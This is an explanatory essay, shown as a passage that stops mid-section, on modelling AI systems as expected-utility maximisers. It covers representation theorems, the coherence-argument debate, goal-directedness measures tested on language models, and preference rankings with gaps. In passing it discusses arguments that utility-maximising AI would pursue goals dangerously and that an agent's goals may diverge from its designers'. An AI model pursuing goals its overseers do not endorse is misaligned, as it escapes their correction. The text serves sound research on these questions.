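# Utility maximisation as a model of machine intelligence: the case for the economic-rationality assumption and its limits

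## What it means to model a machine as a utility maximiser

Utility maximisation is a model of choice that economists built to describe people and firms, and that computer scientists later applied to machines. An agent is anything that selects among options. The model assigns each possible result a number that reflects how the agent ranks it, and predicts that the agent will select whatever scores highest. Much AI theory starts from this model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats expected utility maximisation as the standard assumption in machine learning and AI safety about how an agent pursues its ends. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians new to the field, gives it as one of two leading views of what an agent is. The other view comes from neuroscience and treats an agent as a predictor that acts to bring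 about the observations it aims at. Levine shows that much of this view can be translated into the language of utility. Whether actual machines fit the model is harder to say, partly because "fit" can mean several things.

### A small decision, with numbers

Suppose a program books train tickets for a user with a meeting at noon. The direct train always arrives in time. A cheaper journey has a tight connection, and if the user misses it, they arrive late. The possible outcomes are cheap and punctual, expensive and punctual, or cheap and late.

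To say that the program *prefers* one outcome to another means, here, only that it would select the one over the other if it could have either for certain. Suppose it prefers the outcomes in the order just given. A *utility function* is an assignment of numbers that respects this order, so that a preferred option always gets a larger number: say 100, 80 and 20. The program also needs *probabilities*. Suppose it puts the chance that the connection holds at 0.7. The *expected utility* of a ticket is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

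- connecting journey: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76
- direct train: 80

So the program buys the direct ticket. If the connection held 80 per cent of the time, the connecting journey would score 84 and the program would switch. At 75 per cent, the two tickets would score the same.

The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. Squaring all three keeps the order the same (10,000, 6,400 and 400), but the connecting journey now averages 7,120 and becomes the preferred option. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, describes this as the difference between ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility, which can also be added and averaged. Multiplying a cardinal utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes no choices. Almost any other change can alter some choice.

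Utility is also distinct from money. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) traces this distinction to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli argued that people weigh the utility of the winnings, not the sum itself. Utility no longer means pleasure either. Jeremy Bentham had defined it as pleasure minus pain, but Doyle recounts that explaining everyday actions that way required exotic pleasures. Economists dropped the psychology, so a booking program can have a utility function without being able to enjoy anything.

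A machine's utility function may differ from its user's. Doyle distinguishes an artificial agent's preferences from the system's utility to its user, its designer and any bystanders. An agent's preferences can differ from its designer's because the designer made a mistake, because the designer intended the difference (one person may write two competing agents), or because the agent revises its preferences with experience. Even if a machine does maximise a utility function, its makers may not endorse that function.

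### The optimisation principle, and three claims behind it

Decision theorists turn this picture into a prediction. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, a doctoral thesis on the mathematics of choice, states the classical version. A system faces a finite set of options, Ω. A function U gives each option a real number, larger for options that the system prefers. In the long run, the system will pick

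x* = argmax U(x), over all x in Ω,

which is simply the option where U is highest. This is the optimisation principle. In the booking example Ω contains two tickets, and U is 76 for one and 80 for the other. The principle concerns where the system ends up. A program new to the railway might buy the connecting ticket for weeks, with several missed meetings to show for it, and the principle would still hold provided it eventually settled on the direct train. The classical version also assumes unlimited power to decide, an assumption that theories of bounded rationality give up.

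Calling a machine a utility maximiser can mean any of three claims, and writers often shift between them. The *descriptive claim* is that an outside observer can describe the agent's choices with a utility function. The *mechanistic claim* is that the agent internally computes and pursues such a function. The *convergence claim* is that learning or evolution leads the agent to maximise utility over time.

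Economists have mostly needed only the descriptive claim. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the traditional requirement that agents maximise expected utility "or act as if they did". Doyle makes the corresponding distinction within AI between explicitly rational choices, which result from calculating and comparing the alternatives, and implicitly rational ones, which merely happen to be the best available. Engineers usually want the implicit kind, because it takes less computation. A booking program with the single rule "buy the direct ticket" would make the same purchases as the calculating program, as long as passengers made the connection less than 75 per cent of the time.

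Beyond that point the two would behave differently, so the difference matters to anyone forecasting what a machine will do. Levine makes the same point with a thermostat, which an observer can describe well enough as pursuing a temperature. But if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room further each time the temperature drops, because nothing in it represents what each mechanism does.

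The descriptive claim can be too easy to satisfy. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utilities are assigned to whole histories of action. Suppose a program chooses tickets by coin toss. If an observer assigns a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of tickets it bought last year and 0 to every other sequence, then its purchases maximised utility. Thoma discusses a milder version of this problem. An agent that seems to rank three outcomes in a circle no longer does so if the observer counts "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" as different outcomes. For the claim to have content, the observer has to fix in advance what counts as the same outcome, and then test the utility function on choices that were not used to fit it.

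In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) counts a decision as directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it optimises the matching utility function. A mouse that wanders a maze at random scores lowest for pursuit of the cheese, and one that always takes the uniquely best turn scores highest. Naudé reports that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) modelled image-classifying neural networks as utility maximisers for which learning is costly, and could predict the performance of 200 such networks with more than 94 per cent accuracy, without retraining them. This is good evidence for the descriptive claim in the case of image classifiers, and it does not depend on assuming that they weigh up outcomes.

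The mechanistic claim needs more evidence than behaviour, because different inner workings can produce the same choices. A program would buy the direct ticket if it put the connection at 70 per cent and gave late arrival a utility of 20, but also if it put the connection at 90 per cent and gave late arrival −200 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, still short of 80). Levine notes that this ambiguity between beliefs and goals cannot be removed without further assumptions, even in principle. Inferring beliefs is much easier when the observer knows the agent's utility function. Levine recounts a theorem of Richens and Everitt that if such an agent chooses nearly optimally across a wide family of deliberate changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The proof varies one condition at a time to find the point where the agent's choice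 switches. In the ticket example, if late arrival is known to have a utility of 20, the booking switches when the connection's reliability reaches 75 per cent. The theorem does not establish whether the agent represents that causal model internally.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) also describes an approach that looks inside the model. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the internal activations of models, some trained with sparse feedback and some with dense, assuming that sparse feedback corresponds to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard distrust both this approach and the behavioural one. A mouse looking for cheese might be after a particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective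 property, and that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

This objection seems right about the descriptive claim but fairly harmless to it, since that claim was always about fit. It is less convincing against the mechanistic claim. A traditional chess program contains a function that scores positions and a search for the move that leads to the best score, and a programmer can read both in the code. Neural networks present a practical difficulty because, as Levine says, even the engineers who design them often cannot follow how they work.

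Levine gives two reasons for the convergence claim. First, competition may eliminate agents whose inconsistent choices leave them open to exploitation. Second, reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, which gives training an explicit objective. Levine adds, however, that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own utility function.

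A machine can converge on the utility-maximising choice without calculating expected utilities. A booking program with no model of the railway would do so if it kept a running average of how each ticket had turned out and gradually shifted towards the better one. Calculating expected utilities also doesn't guarantee that a machine will make the best choice. In Levine's example, a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address could calculate them correctly and still leave the pizza on the highway.

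All three claims are factual. Whether an agent *ought* to maximise expected utility is a separate question, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat it separately in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They observe that researchers who readily admit that people fall short of this standard have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will meet it. That assumption is a convergence claim, and an argument about what rationality requires is not enough to establish it.

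### From economics to machines

The modern theory dates from 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical utility from conditions on preferences in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They noted that economists already called an individual "rational" who tries to obtain a maximum of utility, but they thought nobody had yet treated the idea satisfactorily. Their main complaint concerned the presence of other agents. Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island, faces an ordinary maximum problem because he controls every variable that affects his result, apart from things like the weather, which he can handle with probabilities. A trader's result also depends on what other traders do, and they are reasoning about the trader in turn. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" and denied that it was a maximum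 problem at all. Their argument limits the simple optimisation principle to agents whose surroundings do not respond strategically.

AI researchers were slow to adopt the theory. Doyle's 1992 survey describes a field dominated by logic, in which a reasoner's beliefs should be consistent and its inferences sound. Doyle sums up logic's guidance as "If it's sound, do it!" A reasoner that followed this advice would miss its deadline while drawing endless valid but worthless conclusions. Goals, the other common tool, mark some results as desirable without ranking them, so a program can't use them to decide whether a slow exact answer is better than a quick rough one. It can make that decision using preferences and utilities. Doyle therefore proposed that economic rationality should be as important in AI as logic, with logic used to describe the possibilities and economics to choose among them.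 Doyle also conceded that the full theory is too demanding for any real reasoner, since it requires probabilities for every contingency and preferences among all possibilities.

By 2015 the proposal had come close to defining the field. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, wrote that AI researchers aim to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called this machine *machina economicus* and suggested that economists' theories might be more relevant to machines than to people, because machines could better respect the idealised assumptions. This is partly because engineers deliberately design machines to be rational. In Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview from the same year, Parkes explained that people in AI frame a problem by asking what to optimise and what they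 know about the world, which correspond to utility and probability. He pointed to an algorithm that had effectively solved a two-player form of poker.

Parkes described the advertising auctions on Google's search pages as another example in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*. When advertisers paid whatever they had bid, their bidding programs drove prices up and down in a sawtooth and overloaded the system. Google changed the rule so that a winner paid the next-highest bid. The new rule was designed for rational participants, and it worked on software too, making an honest bid sensible and settling the price cycles.

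Parkes never expected machines to be perfectly rational. The poker result took decades and covered a restricted game, some problems are computationally intractable, and machines might depart from rationality in ways of their own. Language models have since added to the reasons for caution. The bidding programs had an objective because somebody wrote one, whereas today's language models begin as predictors of text, as Levine describes, and acquire their habits as agents through later stages of training. The argument that machines will fit the theory because their designers give them an objective therefore applies to language models only if training gives them one. Naudé counts reward functions and loss functions (measures of error that training reduces) among the AI counterparts to the utility function, but these quantities steer training and do not settle what the trained system then pursues.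 Even so, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds work on aligning AI with human values still relying on rational choice theory and expected utility.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, each with different limits. Theorems establish exactly when a utility function can describe a set of choices, and when only a looser ranking can, but not whether a given machine meets the conditions. Arguments from exploitation give a reason to expect convergence, since others could exploit an agent whose choices conflict, but only where such exploiters exist and the agent can change. Results on training bear directly on convergence, and sometimes on mechanism, because researchers control the reward and can examine the trained system. Models in which computation reduces an agent's utility, or in which the agent lags behind a changing environment, predict how far and in what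 pattern behaviour should fall short of the maximum, which makes the descriptive claim testable. Simulations of interacting learners can show that convergence fails when agents learn together, but not how often this happens outside small games. Choice experiments on language models, and tests of whether their stated probabilities are consistent, check the descriptive claim on real systems under controlled questioning. Records of agents at work check it under the conditions people care about most, but with far less control over the causes of behaviour.

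## Theorems on when choices can be described by a utility function

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the descriptive claim, that a utility function fits an agent's choices, is true exactly when those choices obey four axioms. Their result is the best-known *representation theorem*, a proof that choices obey certain axioms if and only if they maximise some function.

### The four axioms

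The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The connecting train journey is a lottery with a 0.7 probability of being cheap and punctual and a 0.3 probability of being cheap and late. An outcome that is certain is a lottery with a single entry. L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them. pL + (1 − p)N is a two-stage lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

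- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness rules out pairs of options that the agent cannot compare, and transitivity rules out circular rankings. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A booking program violates continuity if it prefers cheaper tickets but rejects any saving that carries even a tiny chance of a late arrival. No probability of lateness makes that program indifferent between the gamble and the safe ticket.

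Independence means that a component shared by two lotteries should not affect the choice between them. People often violate this axiom, even though it seems reasonable. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain £1 million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, and many take the chance of £5 million. If we set the utility of getting nothing to 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(£1m) to exceed 0.10 × u(£5m), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function satisfies both. The two problems differ only in an 89 per cent component that both options share, which pays £1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second.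 Most rival theories of choice under risk drop or relax independence.

### How choices yield numbers

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the theorem guarantees a function u on outcomes such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expectation of some function obeys the axioms. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point, so any other function that works equals a × u + b, where a is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in scale and zero point.

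The proof is also a recipe. Let A be cheap and punctual, B expensive and punctual, and C cheap and late, with A ≻ B ≻ C. The scale is arbitrary, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. By continuity there is some lottery over A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B. To find it, an observer can vary the reliability of the connection until the program has no preference between the tickets. Suppose this happens at 70 per cent. Then

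u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

(The program with utilities of 100, 80 and 20 was indifferent at 75 per cent. Subtracting 20 from each utility and dividing by 80 gives 1, 0.75 and 0.)

The observer can use these numbers to predict choices it has never seen. Suppose engineering works leave the direct train with a 50 per cent chance of running. If it doesn't run, the user gets a refund and arrives late on a cheap slow train, which is outcome C. The connecting ticket's chance of delivering A has fallen to 40 per cent. The direct ticket scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the connecting ticket 0.4, so the program should buy the connecting ticket. This follows from independence. The program finds B exactly as good as a 70/30 lottery over A and C, so the observer can replace B with that lottery inside the direct ticket. The direct ticket then amounts to a 35 per cent chance of A, compared with 40 per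 cent for the connecting ticket. If the program buys the direct ticket anyway, either it violates an axiom or its preferences have changed.

This is a large saving in description. With ten outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, and ten numbers settle every choice among them.

### Savage's addition: probabilities from choices

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given. That suits a roulette wheel, but travellers aren't given the odds of missing a connection. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from choices.

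Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, buying the connecting ticket leads to A in the states where the connection holds and to C in the others. Preferences among acts can reveal the probability an agent assigns to an event. Suppose the agent can choose between winning a prize if the connection holds and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the agent is indifferent when the urn contains 70 red balls, it treats the connection as 70 per cent likely to hold. Savage did not need an urn, because one of his axioms lets the observer divide the world into events as improbable as necessary.

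Savage's axioms require the agent's preferences to keep beliefs and tastes separate. The size of the prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on, and its ranking of consequences must not depend on the event that brings them about. Savage also required a complete and transitive ranking of acts, and a counterpart of independence called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, those consequences should not affect the choice between them. An agent that satisfies all the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point.

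Savage can separate beliefs from goals because he uses far more choices than a single ticket purchase and assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Without the second assumption, choices leave beliefs and goals ambiguous, as Levine argues. If lateness may be worse on rainy days, the agent's choices depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the utilities in that state. An observer can double the probability of rain, halve the utilities that apply in rain, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and predict the same behaviour.

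Another practical obstacle, which Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, is that Savage's framework covers an agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison. Andrews adds that some axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite collection of options, so no finite record of behaviour could confirm them. Economists have therefore proved theorems for finite records, including Afriat's on purchases within a budget. Andrews describes one by Echenique and Saito (2015) that corresponds to Savage's. Suppose an agent divides its money between securities that pay out if it rains and securities that pay out if it stays dry. If it holds more of the rain securities and fewer of the dry ones on Tuesday than on Monday, the price of the rain securities relative to the dry ones must not have been higher on Tuesday. The full condition extends this check to longer chains of comparisons.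 If the record passes, all of it is consistent with some probabilities and some utility function in which extra money never becomes more valuable as the agent gets richer.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems establish that a utility function exists, not how an agent makes its decisions. An agent could satisfy every axiom by consulting a table of answers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes it legitimate to calculate with averages. The observer works out the utility function from the agent's choices, so "maximise expected utility" is not an instruction to look up some quantity and raise it.

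The axioms do not restrict what an agent wants. A program that consistently prefers its users to miss their meetings can still be described by a utility function. Andrews proposes using the finite-record tests to evaluate and train language models, since the tests need no human labels, but warns that the beliefs and goals of a model that passes them all "could be terrible".

The theorems also apply only to systems that satisfy their axioms, and no real system has to. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models against all four axioms. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that used more tokens for reasoning complied much better. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), 36 of 60 sets of choices by five models fitted a single ranking. One kind of failure comes from how these models produce text. A language model gives every token in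 its vocabulary some probability and, unless its sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) is zero, draws from all of them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness for such a model as always answering with one of the options on offer, and shows that this is unattainable at any positive temperature unless software blocks the other tokens. This property is narrower than von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness. Because the chance of a stray answer may be negligible, a test on a real system should measure how far the system falls short of an axiom, not only whether it does.

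### The twitching robot

A different worry, which also came up with the program that buys tickets by coin toss, is that the conditions are too easy to meet. The best-known statement of the general objection is Rohin Shah's AI Alignment Forum post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*.

A robot that only twitches can be described as perfectly maximising a utility function. Let h be the entire history of the world up to some moment, and a an action the robot might take next. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise. The robot then collects 1 at every step, which is the maximum, and a robot that behaved differently would collect less. The same construction works equally well for a chess champion or a thermostat.

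The axioms allow this because most of them concern lotteries. As Shah points out, if the observer knows exactly what each action leads to, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of outcomes. The observer can meet that requirement by ranking the history that happened above all others.

If random numbers drive the robot's motors, it will not guard its batteries so that it can go on twitching, though this utility function might suggest that it would. Its behaviour still gets the highest possible score under U. The function only restates the behaviour, so it cannot predict anything that the observer has not already put into it.

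Shah was criticising an argument that superintelligent machines would be dangerous. In that argument, people could not catch such a machine making inconsistent choices, so they should model it as an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers pursue their goals in dangerous ways. But being an expected utility maximiser does not make a machine dangerous, because the twitching robot is one too. Shah left open a separate argument, that people are likely to build goal-directed machines because they want things done.

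### Putting the content back

One reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. MacDermott mentions two ways, leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function or penalising complicated functions. If utility depends only on the robot's final position, for example, the function cannot reward each twitch.

The restriction can be too loose or too tight. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, observes that the twitching agent might also be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case it maximises its utility whatever it does. So the observer has to exclude constant functions as well, or give no credit for fitting them. A restriction that lets only location and money count would be too tight. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they began with less money, so the trip would count as a mistake, even though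 the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris and did.

Another reply is to ask whether a utility function helps with prediction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object perfectly maximises some utility function, namely the one that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour. But it argues that if it is a good idea for an observer to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. Modelling the twitching robot this way is not a good idea, because "random numbers drive the motors" is far shorter than a list of every twitch and predicts the next one at least as well. For a chess program, "it is trying to win" predicts its moves better than any other description of similar length.

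Grace also objects to the form of Shah's argument. Although every behaviour is compatible with maximisation, some may be more likely than others from a maximiser. Behaviour that an observer can interpret as consistent may also conflict with the agent's internal preferences. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change. This is a fair point about the mechanistic claim, and it means that the triviality objection is strongest against purely behavioural definitions of preference. But it assumes that the machine has something like preferences inside it and that these concern fairly ordinary things such as money or points, and the theorems establish neither assumption.

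### A measure of goal-directedness, step by step

MacDermott proposed a numerical measure based on the predictive reply, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the worked example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

First, the observer picks a candidate goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

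The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave, without assuming that it is perfectly competent. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, the method takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. This produces a family of predictions with a single adjustable parameter, the inverse temperature β:

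P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

At β = 0 the predicted mouse picks a direction at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more reliably.

The observer then chooses the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability of what the mouse did, which here is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

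Finally, the observer subtracts the score of a pure guess, ln 0.5 = −0.69. A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five then scores 0.19, little more than a quarter of the maximum of 0.69, which a mouse scores if it always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

Subtracting the guess solves the problem of the indifferent agent, because a constant utility function predicts no better than chance and so scores zero. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score, which is consistent with the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. A drawback is that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott notes that giving worse-than-random performance a negative sign would fix this. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, because a longer record can contain more evidence.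 Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

If the observer has no specific goal to test, the method searches a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott tried both versions in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As the agent took more of its steps at random, both scores fell towards zero. When the goal region grew from one square to several, the score for the official goal fell even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success in an easy task is weak evidence that the agent was trying. The score from the search stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the official one.

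The triviality problem partly remains. If the observer lets utility depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, and MacDermott accepts that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little for this reason. The observer still has to decide what the goal could be about. The observer must also be able to run other behaviours in the same environment, and the method may need too much computation for large environments.

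Rajcic and Søgaard object to the measure using the example of a maze without cheese. The example seems harmless if the score represents evidence, since nobody can learn what a mouse wants from an outcome it could not affect. Their example with two mice is harder to dismiss. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and one that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the methods that handle this become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's warning about Crusoe and the trader therefore also applies to measuring goals.

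*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes a measure that doesn't require naming a goal. The measure is the probability of getting a given pattern of behaviour by drawing a reward function at random and solving for near-optimal behaviour, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing behaviour at random. In 10,000 small artificial environments, whether the agent stayed put best distinguished the two kinds of behaviour. Agents that scored as goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. The measure also depends on the choice of reward functions. If the random rewards attached to whole histories, almost any behaviour would be as likely to be optimal as any other, and the ratio would be close to 1 regardless of the behaviour.

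### Applying the measures to language models

An agent can miss a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a group that included Shah, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable with full use of its abilities − random).

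One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy readings of each block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder 18 cm and the model 17 cm, the model would score two thirds.

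Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a real trait, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks and those models are now several generations old. Everitt and colleagues also note that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may have been trading tower height against brevity. A low score is therefore evidence against one utility function, but a different one might still fit.

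In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes to a goal square. The model chose optimal steps less often in larger and more obstructed mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, as one would expect if the goal guided it rather than some quirk of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken steps led towards the key. A utility function that gives keys a little value of their own would fit this behaviour, but so would a habit of fetching keys learned from text about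 games and puzzles.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the model's estimates of its own location and the goal's. They found a coarse map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such probes can help an observer distinguish the model's beliefs from its goals when behaviour alone is ambiguous. A move that looks like a failure to pursue the goal in the real maze may be sensible given the model's internal map.

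## Rankings that no single number can capture

Researchers who measure goal-directedness usually start from a utility function, such as one that assigns +1 to reaching a piece of cheese. But an agent can follow a clear ranking perfectly and still have no utility function. This happens when some pairs of options are unranked, and it can also happen when every pair is ranked but one consideration takes absolute priority over another.

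### The casino owner

A *preorder* is a ranking in which every option is at least as good as itself, and if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. A preorder may leave some pairs of options unranked.

Hack illustrates this with a casino owner who is choosing a new game. Gamblers bet on one or more outcomes of a random draw, and win if one of them comes up. The owner wants the draw to be hard to bet on. A gambler who can back one outcome will back the likeliest, a gambler who can back two will back the likeliest two, and so on. The owner therefore likes one game at least as much as another only if it gives gamblers no better chance for any number of outcomes backed. Here are two games with three outcomes each:

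| Gambler's chance of winning | p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single outcome | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Best two outcomes | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Game q is harder to beat when the player picks one outcome, and game p is harder when the player picks two, so the owner doesn't prefer either game to the other. The owner would prefer a game with three equally likely outcomes to both.

Mathematicians call this ranking *majorization*. Economists first used it to compare distributions of income. In an equivalent definition, moving probability from a likelier outcome to a less likely one makes a game more uncertain, much as moving money from rich to poor makes incomes more equal. When games have only two outcomes, every pair is ranked and the fairer coin is always better, but with three or more outcomes, infinitely many pairs are unranked.

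No utility function can represent the owner's preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and the owner doesn't rank p and q. Giving either one the larger number would imply a preference the owner doesn't have. Giving them equal numbers would imply that the owner is indifferent between them, which is also false. Under p′ = (0.59, 0.205, 0.205), gamblers have a chance of 0.59 with one outcome and 0.795 with two, and the owner prefers p′ to p. If the owner were indifferent between p and q, they would have to prefer p′ to q as well, but p′ and q are unranked.

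The same test can help distinguish a gap from a tie in a machine's preferences. If an experimenter forces a machine to choose and it picks each option half the time, either explanation fits. A small improvement to one option should break a tie but need not close a gap. If the machine chooses noisily, the test takes many trials, because even in a tie a small improvement would only slightly change how often the machine picks each option.

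### What a single function can still do

In practice, people often replace the full ranking with one measure of uncertainty, usually Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy of p is about 0.950 and that of q about 0.943, so p counts as more uncertain by this measure. An owner who looked for the lowest top probability would choose q instead.

If the owner likes one game at least as much as another, both measures give it at least as high a score. A function with this property is called a *monotone*. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones*, sort preorders by the kinds of monotone they allow. A constant function is a monotone, but it contains no information about preferences. The top probability is more useful, but it gives q and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) the same score, although the owner prefers the latter. Entropy gives the latter a higher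 score because it is a *strict monotone*, meaning that a preferred game always gets a strictly higher score.

An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no best option, but it can still choose a *maximal* one, meaning that it prefers no other available option. Hack and colleagues show that a strict monotone exists exactly when there is a function whose maximum, wherever it has one, is always a maximal option, whatever set of options the agent faces. Entropy is a strict monotone, so an owner who maximises it will never pass over a game they prefer. An owner who minimises the top probability might choose q even though they prefer (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and it is available.

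But the function may not predict which maximal option the agent will choose. Suppose a regulator requires the first outcome to be exactly 25 percentage points likelier than the second. Hack proves that a continuous range of maximal games satisfies this constraint, from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to about (0.417, 0.167, 0.417). Along that range, gamblers' best single bet steadily worsens while their best pair steadily improves. Maximising entropy selects roughly (0.466, 0.216, 0.318), but the owner's preferences don't favour that game over the others. The convergence claim must therefore be weaker for agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent ends up at some maximal option, but its preferences alone may not determine which one.

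Replacing a ranking with a number can also lead to false predictions about individual steps. *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) gives an example from physics. A box has three compartments, with half the gas in the first and half in the second. If someone removes the walls, a rule that allows every increase in entropy would allow the gas to spread itself as two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, because that state has higher entropy (0.868 against 0.693). But the first compartment would have to become more crowded, which is the opposite of diffusion. Majorization leaves the two states unranked and so correctly rules the change out. Likewise, an agent with incomplete preferences need not make a move merely because some summary score would rise.

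### Using several functions together

A set of functions can sometimes represent a ranking that no single function can. In a *multi-utility*, the agent likes x at least as much as y exactly when *every* function in the set scores x at least as high as y. A simple multi-utility for the casino owner's ranking consists of the gambler's best chance of winning when backing one outcome, when backing two, and so on, each with a minus sign. A game with n outcomes needs n − 1 of these functions, since backing all n always wins. That makes two for p and q, and 36 for a roulette wheel with 37 pockets.

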